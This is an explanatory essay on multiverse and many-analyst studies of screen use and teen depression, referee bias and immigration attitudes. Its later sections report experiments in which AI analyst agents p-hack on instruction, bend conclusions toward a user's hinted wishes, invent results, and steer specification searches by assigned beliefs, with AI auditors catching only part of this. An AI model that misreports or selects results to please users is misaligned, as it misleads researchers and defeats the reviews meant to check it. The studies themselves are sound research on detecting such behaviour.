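Weighting by fit also brings back the problem of the first-aid visits in the overtime example. If closeness to parents is a consequence of social media use and also predicts depression well, the method will give more weight to models that include it, and the estimate will be too small. Semken and Rossell accept that their method can't replace theory in the choice of controls. But the problem strengthens one of their results, because they still found a sizeable association between social media and depressive symptoms with closeness to parents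 and attitude to school among their controls. So the disputed controls alone can't explain why Orben and Przybylski's median with controls was only −0.005. That median also covers television, games and the parents' answers.

### When splitting is cherry-picking

Separating girls from boys is reasonable, but so is separating younger from older teenagers, or rich from poor. Anyone who tries enough splits will find a group in which the association is unusually strong. Two sexes and five kinds of technology use already make ten combinations, and Twenge and her colleagues emphasized one of them most.

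Luck in the sample is a poor explanation for their result. The British regressions have a median standard error of 0.010, which would rise to about 0.014 with half as many teenagers. If there were no association in any of ten independent groups, the most negative of the ten estimates would average about −0.02, far from −0.11. In samples this large, the estimate for the chosen group may be accurate, as the factory manager's 10% was, and still mislead readers who take it as a result about teenagers and screens in general.

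Other research gives some support for treating girls separately. Haidt cites earlier studies that found stronger associations among girls, although one of the main ones used the same British survey and so isn't independent. Better evidence comes from Orben, who is on the other side of the dispute. In *Improving Data*, a later chapter of her thesis, she followed the same people over several years and found that social media use and life satisfaction predicted each other over time among girls, though the effects were small. She found few significant relations among boys.

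Semken and Rossell also tested directly whether the association between heavy social media use and depressive symptoms differed by gender. On a scale from 1 to 10, it was 1.1 points weaker for boys than for girls. But when they divided the teenagers into those above and below a clinical cutoff, the difference was no longer significant. They attribute this to the information lost by turning a score into a yes or no, which is plausible. Still, the significance of the gender difference is fragile in the sense used here, while the association for both sexes together held up under either coding.

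### New methods, the same split

Two recent papers that reanalysed the British survey with newer statistics also disagree. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) treats the specifications of a multiverse somewhat like the studies in a meta-analysis. It uses the 1,667 specifications, one for each measure of well-being, that include the controls and measure technology use overall. It finds a Bayes factor of 49.7 in favour of no association, meaning the data are about 50 times more probable if the average association is zero than under the alternative.

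*The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (2026) tests each pairing of a technology with an outcome, using 14 controls. An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, so a large value is evidence against chance. For social media and teenagers' own reports of depressive symptoms, the e-value is 1,851 and the odds ratio is 3.02, with an interval from 1.37 to 6.68. The evidence for an association with low self-esteem is much weaker, with an e-value of 15.7 and an interval consistent with no association. The paper describes its conclusions as the opposite of Orben and Przybylski's.

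Each result is believable as an answer to its own question. The 2025 paper averages over all technology and over measures of well-being from both parents and teenagers. The 2026 paper separates social media from other technology and depression from other measures of well-being. Better statistics therefore can't end the dispute, because the choice of what to average largely determined the answer.

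### Honest disagreement or a grid chosen for its result

Both sides had a motive to build a grid that gave the answer they wanted. Twenge had been warning about screens for years, and Orben began her research after writing a critical blog post about Twenge's 2017 paper. Orben checked where the choices in that paper fell on her curves for Monitoring the Future. Counting from the most negative estimate, they were at the 12th percentile for social media (about one specification in eight was at least as negative), the 15th and 16th for television, and the 55th for reading news online. Three of the four results are nearer the harmful end, but all four use the same unusual combination of well-being questions, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

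Rohrer and colleagues use this dispute as an example of a multiverse that failed to persuade. They warn that researchers may decide which options are equivalent based on what suits their result. To guard against cherry-picked grids, Del Giudice and Gangestad require a detailed reason for every option, based on theory or evidence. That helps, but a clever analyst can find a good reason for an option after choosing it, and both sides here have good reasons for most of their choices.

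An analyst's reason for a choice is more convincing if they also apply it where it weakens their case. If closeness to parents could result from social media use, it could also result from binge drinking, so anyone who compares the two should drop it as a control from both regressions. An analyst who plots a separate curve for girls should also plot one for boys and one for every other kind of technology use. Running the opponent's grid and then changing one choice at a time also helps readers see which change matters. If an analyst reports only the combined effect of four changes, the result may depend on one that few readers would accept.

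Showing that an analysis was chosen before the results were known is stronger evidence against cherry-picking than giving a reason for the choice. Researchers normally show this by preregistering, but Orben notes that they can't convincingly prove they haven't already looked at data that anyone can download. Monitoring the Future surveys teenagers every year, so the two sides could solve this problem by publishing their grids of specifications before the next results come out.

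By these standards, this looks more like an honest disagreement than two sets of specifications rigged to produce opposite results. Orben and Przybylski published separate results for social media, for teenagers' own answers and for regressions without controls, and critics based much of their case on those results. Twenge and her colleagues reproduced the original findings before changing anything. The two sides' estimates are also closer than their conclusions suggest. According to After Babel, Orben's 2020 review put the correlation between social media use and well-being between −0.10 and −0.15 for girls and boys together, and Haidt's estimate for girls is about 0.20 in the harmful direction. The remaining disagreement is mostly about causes and about how large a correlation has to be before parents and governments should act on it.

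## Red cards in soccer: 29 human teams and thousands of AI analyses

Both sides of the dispute about teenagers had taken a public position before they chose their specifications. A *many-analyst study* avoids most of this problem. Independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data, and they don't need a significant result to get published. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

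The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. For each of 146,028 player-referee pairs, the data listed how many matches the two had shared and how many red cards the referee had given the player. Two people who didn't know the research question had rated the skin tone of 1,586 players from photographs. The data gave each player's club and league only at the time of collection, so a red card from 2006 might appear under a club that the player joined in 2013.

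The 61 analysts included professors and doctoral students from psychology, economics, sociology and other fields. After a first round, the teams commented on each other's methods without seeing the results, and could then revise their own. The 29 final analyses used 21 different sets of control variables.

The estimates are odds ratios that compare the players with the darkest skin with those with the lightest. They ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant effect in the other direction. A player gets a red card in only about 0.4% of games, so an odds ratio of 1.31 means roughly one extra red card in 800 games. These are six of the 29 results:

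| Method | Controls | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 2 | 0.89 (0.49–1.60) | No |
| Multilevel linear regression | 3 | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) | Yes |
| Ordinary linear regression | 7 | 1.18 (0.95–1.41) | No |
| Bayesian multilevel logistic regression | 2 | 1.31 (1.09–1.57) | Yes |
| Tobit regression | 3 | 2.88 (1.03–11.47) | Yes |
| Poisson regression | 1 | 2.93 (0.11–78.66) | No |

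The split between 20 significant and 9 nonsignificant results makes the teams look more divided than they were. The team with an estimate of 1.03 counts as having found an effect, while the team with 2.93 does not because its estimate is so imprecise. Six of the nine nonsignificant results have an interval that includes the median of 1.31, so they don't contradict the majority. Of the 29 estimates, 26 lie between 0.89 and 1.48.

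Silberzahn and colleagues tried to explain why the teams' estimates differed and mostly failed. Team leaders' beliefs before seeing the data had a correlation of only 0.14 with their final estimates. Methods that other teams rated highly gave a median estimate of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest. Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed among themselves about as much as the others did. With only 29 teams, though, these comparisons could easily miss a moderate relationship. The 95% interval for the correlation with prior beliefs runs from −0.25 to 0.49.

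These teams had little reason to p-hack and knew that others would inspect their work, yet their results still differed. So a critic who makes an effect disappear with another competent analysis has shown that the result is fragile, but not that anyone cherry-picked it. Silberzahn and colleagues add that preregistration would not have narrowed the spread of results.

The final count includes some choices that teams made after seeing results. Once all the results were out, the leader of one team noticed that controlling for club and league might explain why some teams had found nothing significant. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these controls to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to submit. There was a good reason to drop the controls, because the club information was out of date for many of the red cards. But, as usually happens in the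 garden of forking paths, nobody raised the matter until the results were known.

### Four readings of one question

Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data in 2021 and blamed much of the disagreement on the question. The organisers never told the teams exactly what to estimate, and the teams' reports suggest at least four interpretations:

- How much more often do dark-skinned players get red cards? This is a simple comparison and needs no controls.
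- Do referees discriminate? Here the analyst has to compare players who differ in skin tone but are otherwise alike, for example in the position they play.
- What best predicts red cards, and is skin tone part of it? Here the analyst keeps whatever improves the model's fit.
- What can an unusual method turn up? Some teams wanted to add variety to the collection.

A control that suits one of these questions can distort the answer to another. Six teams controlled for the number of goals a player had scored. A player who gets a red card has to leave the field and misses at least the next match, so he has less time to score. Goals may therefore help predict red cards, but a regression meant to measure discrimination should leave them out because they are partly a consequence of red cards, like the first-aid visits in the overtime example.

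Auspurg and Brüderl chose the question about discrimination and ran every combination of the choices they thought it left open. Age, height and weight could each be left out, included as a linear term, or included as a curve. The player's position could be left out or coded in 5 or 12 categories. The model could include his club, his country or neither, and could include or omit his share of victories. These choices give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 logistic regressions.

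| Analyses | Number | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teams | 29 | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| All teams except the two with the largest estimates | 27 | 1.31 | 0.18 |
| Teams that clearly asked about discrimination | 10 | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| Auspurg and Brüderl's models | 486 | 1.28 | 0.06 |

Two teams account for most of the fall in standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.06. Without their estimates of 2.88 and 2.93, the standard deviation among the teams is 0.18. The estimates from the 486 models were also bound to vary less than those from any group of people, because the models all use the same type of regression and the same prepared data. Auspurg and Brüderl acknowledge that their method leaves out coding errors and differences in data preparation. The ten teams that clearly asked about discrimination are a fairer comparison, since they made their own decisions about regression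 and data preparation. Their standard deviation of 0.10 suggests that agreeing on the question removes slightly less than half of the spread that remains without the two outliers.

Of the 486 estimates, 68% were significant, almost the same share as among the 29 teams (69%), so agreement about significance did not improve. Yet all 486 were above 1. The estimated effects were mostly similar in size, and the evidence was just strong enough for the p-values to fall on both sides of 0.05.

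Auspurg and Brüderl nevertheless doubt that their consistent result shows discrimination. The data don't include the minutes each man played or how often he committed fouls. Controlling for a missing factor that had a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards would make the effect nonsignificant, and they think such factors are fairly likely to exist. They also found that players with darker skin received fewer yellow cards, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias among referees. A multiverse analysis can't reveal error from missing factors, because all 486 models lack the same information.

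### The same data, analysed by AI

The project with 29 teams took 20 months. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with *AI analysts*, language model agents that write and run their own analysis code. They used four language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 235B from Alibaba. Each analyst had up to an hour to clean the data, choose and run a statistical model, and say whether the results supported the hypothesis.

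Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance, so that the analysts could not disagree merely because one reported an odds ratio and another a difference in risk. They also added two more datasets:

| Data | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer players and referees | Players with dark skin get more red cards | Difference in the probability of a red card, after adjustment |
| A randomised trial of AI help for programmers | AI help makes tasks take longer | Ratio of completion times with and without AI, allowing for differences between programmers |
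| American election surveys since 1948 | People who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology | Standardised coefficient of TV news in a linear regression |

One reason for the extra datasets is that the soccer study is famous, so its conclusions were probably in the models' training data. In pilot runs, some analysts repeated the published findings instead of analysing the data, and others confidently reported made-up results. Bertran and colleagues therefore had an AI auditor, also based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each run's full transcript and check that the report matched the calculations, that the analyst had estimated the right quantity, and that the methods were sound. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

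The runs that passed still produced different results. In the election surveys, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of controls, the type of regression, the method for calculating standard errors and whether the analyst combined survey years. The soccer and programming analyses varied in similar ways.

Bertran and colleagues specified less of the estimand than Auspurg and Brüderl did, so the spread that remained does not necessarily contradict Auspurg and Brüderl. The instructions specified the units of the answer and which groups to compare, but not the causal assumptions that determine what to control for. The AI analysts chose the controls themselves, and an "adjusted" difference in the risk of a red card can be adjusted for a player's position, his club, the goals he scored or all three. In Auspurg and Brüderl's view, some of those choices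 change the question.

The programming trial is less open to this objection. The experimenters had decided at random when programmers could use AI, so leaving out a control does not normally bias the estimate. The analyses still differed considerably, for instance in how they treated recorded times of zero and modelled differences between programmers. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from technical choices that remain even when everyone is asking the same question.

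### Asking for a result

Bertran and colleagues could also change the analysts' motives while keeping everything else the same, which is hard to do with human teams. They wrote five versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. A fourth asked the analyst to search for specifications that supported the hypothesis while staying within conventional practice, and a fifth openly encouraged p-hacking.

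The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the version that called it implausible and the one that encouraged p-hacking. The gap was 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial, with soccer in between. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, and the human teams' prior beliefs had a similarly modest effect.

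These gaps show how far a determined user can shift the conclusions, but not how often AI analysts cherry-pick on their own, because the analysts with the largest shifts were following instructions. The gaps are also differences in yes-or-no verdicts. When the evidence is close to the usual threshold, a small change in the estimate can reverse the verdict, so a 66-point gap doesn't necessarily mean that the estimates moved very far.

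The auditor rejected far more of the runs that had gone looking for support:

| Runs rejected | Called implausible | Neutral | Called plausible | Told to seek support | Encouraged to p-hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31% | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |
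| All four | 21% | 23% | 22% | 53% | 57% |

Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the framings but did not close it. Bertran and colleagues don't say whether the figures of 34 and 66 points are based on all runs or only those that passed. According to the auditor's comments, the analysts told to seek support searched through specifications and overstated their findings much more often than the others.

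Rejection rates differed widely between models. When encouraged to p-hack, Qwen3 Coder failed the audit 84% of the time and Claude Haiku only 32%. We can't tell from the rejection rates alone whether Haiku followed the instruction less often or followed it in ways that looked more legitimate. Claude Sonnet had the fewest rejections overall, but the auditor was also Claude Sonnet and may have been lenient towards work that resembled its own.

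The experimenters knew which AI analysts had been told to look for a particular result, so they could measure how well an audit detects selection. The auditor rejected about 55% of the runs by those analysts and about 22% of the others. Suppose one analyst in ten had been given such instructions. Out of 1,000 runs, the auditor would reject 55 of the 100 by those analysts and 198 of the other 900. Only about a fifth of the rejected runs would come from analysts told to look for a particular result. The rest would be rejected for faults such as estimating the wrong quantity or inventing numbers. A rejection is therefore a good reason not to rely on an analysis, but weak evidence that it was cherry-picked. Passing the audit is not strong evidence that an analysis wasn't cherry-picked either, since the auditor passed nearly half of the runs by analysts told to look for a particular result.

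The auditor also had much better evidence than an ordinary reader, because it could see every step of the analysis, including steps that the report left out. If an analyst searched for support and the auditor approved its estimate, that estimate looks like any other dot on a specification curve.

Even a complete transcript can't reveal selection that takes place between runs. Bertran and colleagues warn that a user can simply repeat an analysis until a favourable one comes up. Suppose a neutral analyst supports the hypothesis in 20% of runs. Separate runs of a model on the same data are independent draws from the analyses it tends to produce, so, unlike the specifications of a single study, they allow simple multiplication. The chance that at least one of ten runs supports the hypothesis is

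1 − 0.8^10 = 89%.

The user can then publish that run with its full transcript, and the auditor will find an honest analysis by an analyst that was not told which result anyone wanted. The user selected the run, and the evidence is in the nine other transcripts, which only the user sees.

### Hints about the desired answer

Many researchers will let an AI analyst know what they hope to find, even though most will not order it to p-hack. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in 640 sessions with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents on four published papers. Bertran and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can adjust their statistical conclusions to suit a researcher's apparent preferences.

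With real data, it is hard to tell which of two conflicting conclusions is wrong. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, avoided this problem by simulating the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built the merger's effect into the data, so they knew the right answer. The effect took time to appear and varied by subgroup, so an analyst had several reasonable ways to look for it.

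They gave the task to fourteen models, with and without hints about the desired result. The models most likely to find the right answer without a hint were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most with one. Allen and Peterson suggest that an analyst who knows more ways to analyse the data also has more ways to reach a welcome conclusion. Training may add to the problem if people give higher ratings to answers they agree with.

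If that pattern is general, better models won't necessarily be harder to steer. Allen and Peterson kept the data and the question the same and changed only what the analyst knew about somebody's wishes. A multiverse analysis varies only the specification, so it isn't designed to measure this kind of unreliability. A result could hold up under every defensible specification, and the AI analyst could still report a different conclusion to please its user.

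Their finding is not easy to reconcile with the small effect of mild framing in the soccer, programming and election analyses. The experiments used different tasks and models, and Bertran and colleagues tested only four models. It would be risky to assume from either study that a particular model will ignore a hint on a particular problem.

### Rerunning one team's analysis

Bertran and colleagues also used AI analysts to check the work of one of the 29 human teams. That team, the economists Nolan Pope and Bryson Pope, had used an ordinary linear regression with seven controls, more than any other team used. Their odds ratio was 1.18, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.41, so they were among the nine teams without a significant result. The AI analysts received the Popes' written specification and could depart from it where they saw a good reason.

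A written specification always leaves something out, such as what to do with players who have no recorded position. If those details mattered, analysts who followed the same specification would get different answers. Here their estimates clustered around the Popes' original one, and the choices the Popes had not written down did not change the conclusion. Bertran and colleagues infer that this specification leaves little hidden freedom. If the estimates had varied widely, the chart of choices would have shown which missing details were responsible, and therefore what the Popes should have specified.

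This is a useful but narrow kind of robustness. It shows that the result does not depend on an unreported detail, but not that the Popes chose the right specification or a typical one, and 22 of the 29 teams had higher estimates. If a thousand analysts are told to compare the factory's incidents in 2020 with those in 2025, they will all report a fall of 10%, but their agreement won't show whether 2020 was a sensible year to start from.

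The test also could not have detected selection. Nothing suggests that the Popes chose their specification for its result, but if they had tried hundreds and kept the one whose result they liked best, the AI analysts would have clustered around it just as closely.

The agreement may also come partly from the models' training data. Every team's report has been online for years, and Auspurg and Brüderl used the Popes' code to prepare their own data, so the models may have encountered this analysis before. Bertran and colleagues class the soccer data as the most exposed of their three datasets. Repeating the test on the team that got 2.93, or on a paper published after the models were trained, would be more informative.

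A narrow spread can also mean that the AI analysts share the same habits, which may differ from those of human analysts. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI models repeat an experiment involving 164 human teams and found that the models' results had a different distribution from the teams'. Bertran and colleagues leave open how much AI analysts' choices of analysis overlap with those people would make, and warn that models may share blind spots from their training.

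In an ordinary specification curve, the researcher lists the options and usually gives each combination the same weight. In a curve made from AI analyses, an option's weight depends on how often the models use it. If all four models nearly always control for a player's position, analyses that don't will hardly appear on the curve, however good the case for them. A result in the middle of such a curve is typical of the models' analyses, but may not be typical of those competent researchers would defend.

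## Immigration and support for welfare: scoring how extreme a reported result is

A specification curve made from AI analyses can also show how extreme a reported result is. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) built a curve from more than 4,000 AI analyses and used it to score 897 human results from a many-analyst study of whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state.

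Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran that study with 161 researchers in 73 teams. The teams received survey data from up to five years between 1985 and 2016. The surveys asked people in 31 countries whether the government should provide jobs, health care, housing and so on. The teams could measure immigration as a *stock*, the share of residents born abroad, or as a *flow*, the net change in that stock. Each team submitted a plan before running its models, and everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of what they found.

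The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. A quarter of their 1,253 estimates were significantly negative, 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for immigrant stocks and flows. They supported the hypothesis in 23 of these, rejected it in 54 (generally because they had found no clear effect) and judged it untestable with these data in 12. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 decisions behind the models, but these and the researchers' characteristics explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. They found no significant link between the results and the researchers' expertise or prior views.

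### Did the results follow the researchers' politics?

Before the analysis began, the organisers had asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau later returned to the answers with the economist George Borjas, and this time they did find a link. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, divided the teams into three groups:

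| Teams | Number | Mean estimate | Mean score from peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | +0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | +0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | +0.03 |

The raw gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams is 0.033. It grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031) when Borjas and Breznau controlled for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size. They think the first study didn't find the link because its regression also controlled for the teams' analytic choices. If researchers' views affect the estimates through those choices, controlling for them hides the effect, just as controlling for first-aid visits hid the effect of overtime.

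Borjas and Breznau attribute about two-thirds of the adjusted gap to five choices: whether to merge the survey questions into one score, whether to measure stocks or flows, whether to model each country and year as a separate level, whether to use all the countries, and whether to include the 2016 survey. They gave each combination of choices the average estimate of the models that used it. If only one team used a combination, that average is the team's own result, so part of the two-thirds follows automatically from the method.

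Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the link to how the regression coded disciplines. Four teams each had a category to themselves, so the regression could attribute their estimates entirely to their discipline, and those estimates did not affect the comparison between political views. These teams supplied 80 estimates that contradicted the claim of bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include them, the link was no longer significant.

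According to a blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the two critics ran 84 regressions and found a significant association in only three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred regression and two close variants. But Borjas and Breznau had also published a specification curve, in which the association was significant at a lenient threshold of 0.10 in 88.2% of 883 regressions. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking*, they say the charge of a coding error is false and see no reason to correct their conclusions.

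So two specification curves lead to different conclusions on the same question, as they did for teenagers. The evidence that politics shaped these results is fragile, because only nine teams were anti-immigration and the gap becomes large only after controlling for discipline.

### Agents with a stated belief

Human researchers differ in many ways besides their beliefs, so the effect of a belief is hard to isolate. Miao and colleagues instead assigned beliefs to AI agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Twenty agents received a paragraph describing them as scientists who wanted tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermines support for redistribution. Another twenty received the opposite description. All forty received the same data and the same request for a rigorous analysis, and none was asked for a particular result.

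Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round, it fitted ten specifications, looked at the results, and decided what to try next. It then chose one of its hundred specifications as its main finding. Among the findings that passed a review, the average for the pro-immigration agents was 0.020 higher than for the anti-immigration agents. Miao and colleagues put the gap among human teams at 0.028 and say the agents reproduced 72% of it.

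The 72% is less reliable than the gap itself. Miao and colleagues counted human teams that had believed the hypothesis beforehand as anti-immigration and those that had doubted it as pro-immigration. But a researcher can welcome immigration and still expect it to weaken support for welfare. The units also seem to differ. The agents reported the change in the probability of supporting a policy per percentage point of immigrants, while the published human estimates are standardised. If Miao and colleagues used the published estimates, as their description suggests, dividing one gap by the other doesn't give a meaningful percentage.

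A test with shuffled data does not require a comparison with people. Miao and colleagues randomly reassigned the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and year, which removed any real link between immigration and attitudes. The two groups of agents still reached opposite conclusions on average, with a gap of 0.008. The gap was two and a half times as large in the real data, probably because real patterns gave the agents more to choose from.

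The gap also remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance, and when they replaced Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They found similar gaps for three other questions: coffee and health, gut bacteria and body weight, and social media and teenagers' mental health. On the social media question, agents that believed social media was harmful reported larger associations than sceptical agents using the same American survey.

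Still, the prompts pushed the agents' assigned beliefs much harder than a researcher does by mentioning a hunch once. The agents had instructions to approach the analysis from their assigned perspective and to trust their own judgement about which findings mattered. The instructions for every round then began with "Recall your perspective on this research question."

### Exploration and selection

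Because the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could see when the two groups' results diverged. The results were nearly identical in the first round. The gap then widened from round to round, and again when each agent chose its main finding. Miao and colleagues call the widening across rounds *exploration* and measure it by how much the gap between the groups' average estimates grew from round 1 to round 10. They call the widening at the final choice *selection* and measure it by how much the gap grew from round 10 to that choice. Both contributed substantially to the final gap for all four questions.

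Suppose an agent working for the factory manager tries all seven start years in the first round and sees that 2020 gives the steepest fall. It spends the next nine rounds comparing shifts and baselines from 2020 onwards, which is exploration. Then it picks the largest fall from its hundred results, which is selection. Even if it picked its final result at random, it would probably report a fall, because most of its results start in 2020.

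The agents' notes show how a belief can guide exploration without obvious dishonesty. Two agents with opposite beliefs ran nearly the same simple regression and got nearly the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the regression "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to add fixed effects for countries and survey years. That objection is reasonable, but the agent raised it after seeing an unwelcome estimate. The anti-immigration agent didn't raise it, though it also applied to that agent's regression.

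This is Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths, with the paths recorded. The agent's earlier estimates influence what it tries next, so exploration can produce a selected result just as the final choice can. A record of only the final choice would not show any selection during exploration.

### What the reviewers could see

Codex, an AI reviewer, checked all 160 of the agents' main findings, from the four questions and two opposing beliefs, and judged 137 (86%) sound. Its pass rates didn't differ significantly between the beliefs. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field checked a sample of 40, with three reviewers per finding, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%).

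These figures are somewhat inflated, because another agent had checked each analysis before the AI review and repaired its method of inference where necessary. The human reviewers also agreed with one another only modestly, and on average each passed 69% of the analyses. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40. Even under a stricter standard, though, many analyses on both sides would have passed.

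The reviewers read a summary of one specification, covering the outcome, the immigration measure, the countries and years, the controls and the standard errors, and judged whether a competent researcher could defend it. That is the right test for whether a specification belongs on the curve, but it can't reveal selection, because an agent with a hundred results can usually find one that is both favorable and defensible. Detecting selection requires comparing the reported specification with the other 99.

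Bertran and colleagues' auditor rejected far more analyses from agents that had been looking for support, but it read full transcripts, and those agents were following explicit instructions to search. In the original study, human peers also gave the pro- and anti-immigration teams lower scores than the moderate teams, without having seen the teams' results. The peers may just have marked down unusual models, though, and Borjas and Breznau point out that an unconventional model can be closer to the truth than the usual one.

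### A curve of 4,392 specifications

To map the possible results, Miao and colleagues added twenty agents with no stated belief, bringing the total to sixty. Each agent produced about a hundred specifications, and 4,392 of the roughly 6,000 remained after review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The median estimate was −0.0017, meaning that each extra percentage point of immigrants was associated with support for welfare 0.17 percentage points lower.

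Some choices made a positive estimate much more or less likely. An odds ratio above 1 means that specifications with that choice were more often positive, allowing for the other choices:

| Choice | Odds ratio for a positive estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Measuring immigration as a flow | 5.3 (2.8–10.1) |
| Pooling all countries | 1.4 (1.2–1.7) |
| Adding country fixed effects | 0.75 (0.63–0.90) |
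| Measuring immigration as a stock | 0.11 (0.08–0.16) |

The pro-immigration agents used flows more often than the anti-immigration agents did, and stocks less often. More generally, the more positive an option's results were on average, the more the pro-immigration agents favoured it. (The plan to add fixed effects was an exception, since country fixed effects tended to make estimates negative.)

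A program could predict the sign of an estimate well from the choices behind it. Given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it rated the first as more likely to be positive 92% of the time. The best predictors were the welfare question, the countries included, the immigration measure, the controls and the statistical method. The choice of survey years was not among them, although including the 2016 survey was one of the five choices that Borjas and Breznau used to explain the gap between human teams.

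The agents' choices predict much more than the human teams' choices explained, partly because predicting the sign of an estimate is easier than predicting its size. The program's accuracy may also be inflated, because each agent's hundred specifications were related and the program could learn from ones very similar to those it had to predict.

Much of the disagreement on the curve may arise because the regressions address different questions. A regression on stocks tests whether support for welfare is lower where many immigrants live, while a regression on flows tests whether it is lower where many have recently arrived. Adding country fixed effects changes the question again, as it did in the regressions about trade unions. Auspurg would probably object to putting all of these regressions on one curve.

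### The m-value

To score a reported result, Miao and colleagues ask how far out on the curve it lies. Let *t* be the reported result and *T* the result of an analysis drawn at random from a stated set of acceptable analyses, run on the same data. The m-value is

*m* = 2 min{P(*T* ≤ *t*), P(*T* ≥ *t*)}.

If 20 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, P(*T* ≥ *t*) is 0.02. The other 980 give a lower result, so 0.02 is the smaller of the two probabilities, and doubling it gives *m* = 0.04. The doubling allows for results that are extreme in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value.

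| Reported result | Analyses at least as far out on that side | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20 of 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Factory manager's 10% fall | 1 of 7 | 0.29 |
| American excess deaths of 18.7% | 1 of 66 | 0.03 |

The manager chose the most flattering start year available, yet his m-value is unremarkable because a grid of seven results can't produce a lower one. The American figure has a low m-value (assuming only one baseline gives it) because it is atypical, even though the underlying finding isn't fragile.

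An m-value compares a result with what other analyses give in the same sample, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis would give in other samples if there were no effect. If the reported analysis is a random draw from the stated set of analyses, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it will be below 0.05 in 5% of cases.

The stated set is usually too large to list by hand, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a procedure that they call *Agentic Bootstrap*:

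1. A language model writes opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral version.
2. Several agents with each belief analyse the data and log every specification they try.
3. Reviewers remove specifications with serious errors.
4. The analyst finds the share of the remaining specifications that lie at least as far out as the reported result, and doubles it.

With 1,000 independent analyses, an m-value of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.009. But specifications from one agent resemble each other and carry less information than independent ones, so Miao and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs. The agents' analyses cost about $100 for the immigration question, and the same set can be used to score every result reported on it.

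For the human results, Miao and colleagues used *Z*-scores, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. The middle 95% of the agents' analyses had *Z*-scores from −5.3 to 2.9, and a result outside that range has an m-value below 0.05. Of the 897 human results, 13.5% (about 121) were outside the range, compared with an expected 5% (about 45). Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human results were outside it, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues call this "consistent with substantial selective reporting".

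### From atypical to selected

The human teams' more extreme results are consistent with selective reporting, but the percentages suggest that p-hacking isn't the main explanation. Every result outside the range from −5.3 to 2.9 is statistically significant, so if 13.5% of all human results and 40% of the significant ones are outside it, about 34% of the human results were significant. The same calculation gives 30% for the agents. The human teams therefore reached significance only slightly more often than the agents did. The main difference is that their significant results were more extreme, and a team that only wanted a significant result would have no need to go beyond −5.3.

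One possible reason is that a *Z*-score depends on both the size of an estimate and its precision. If two analysts both estimate an effect of −0.002, but with standard errors of 0.001 and 0.00025, their *Z*-scores are −2 and −8, and only the second would get a low m-value. Standard errors vary a lot here because the surveys contain about 150,000 people but only about 107 combinations of country and year. An analyst who treats each person as separate evidence about the effect of immigration will get a much smaller standard error than one who accounts for the grouping by country and year.

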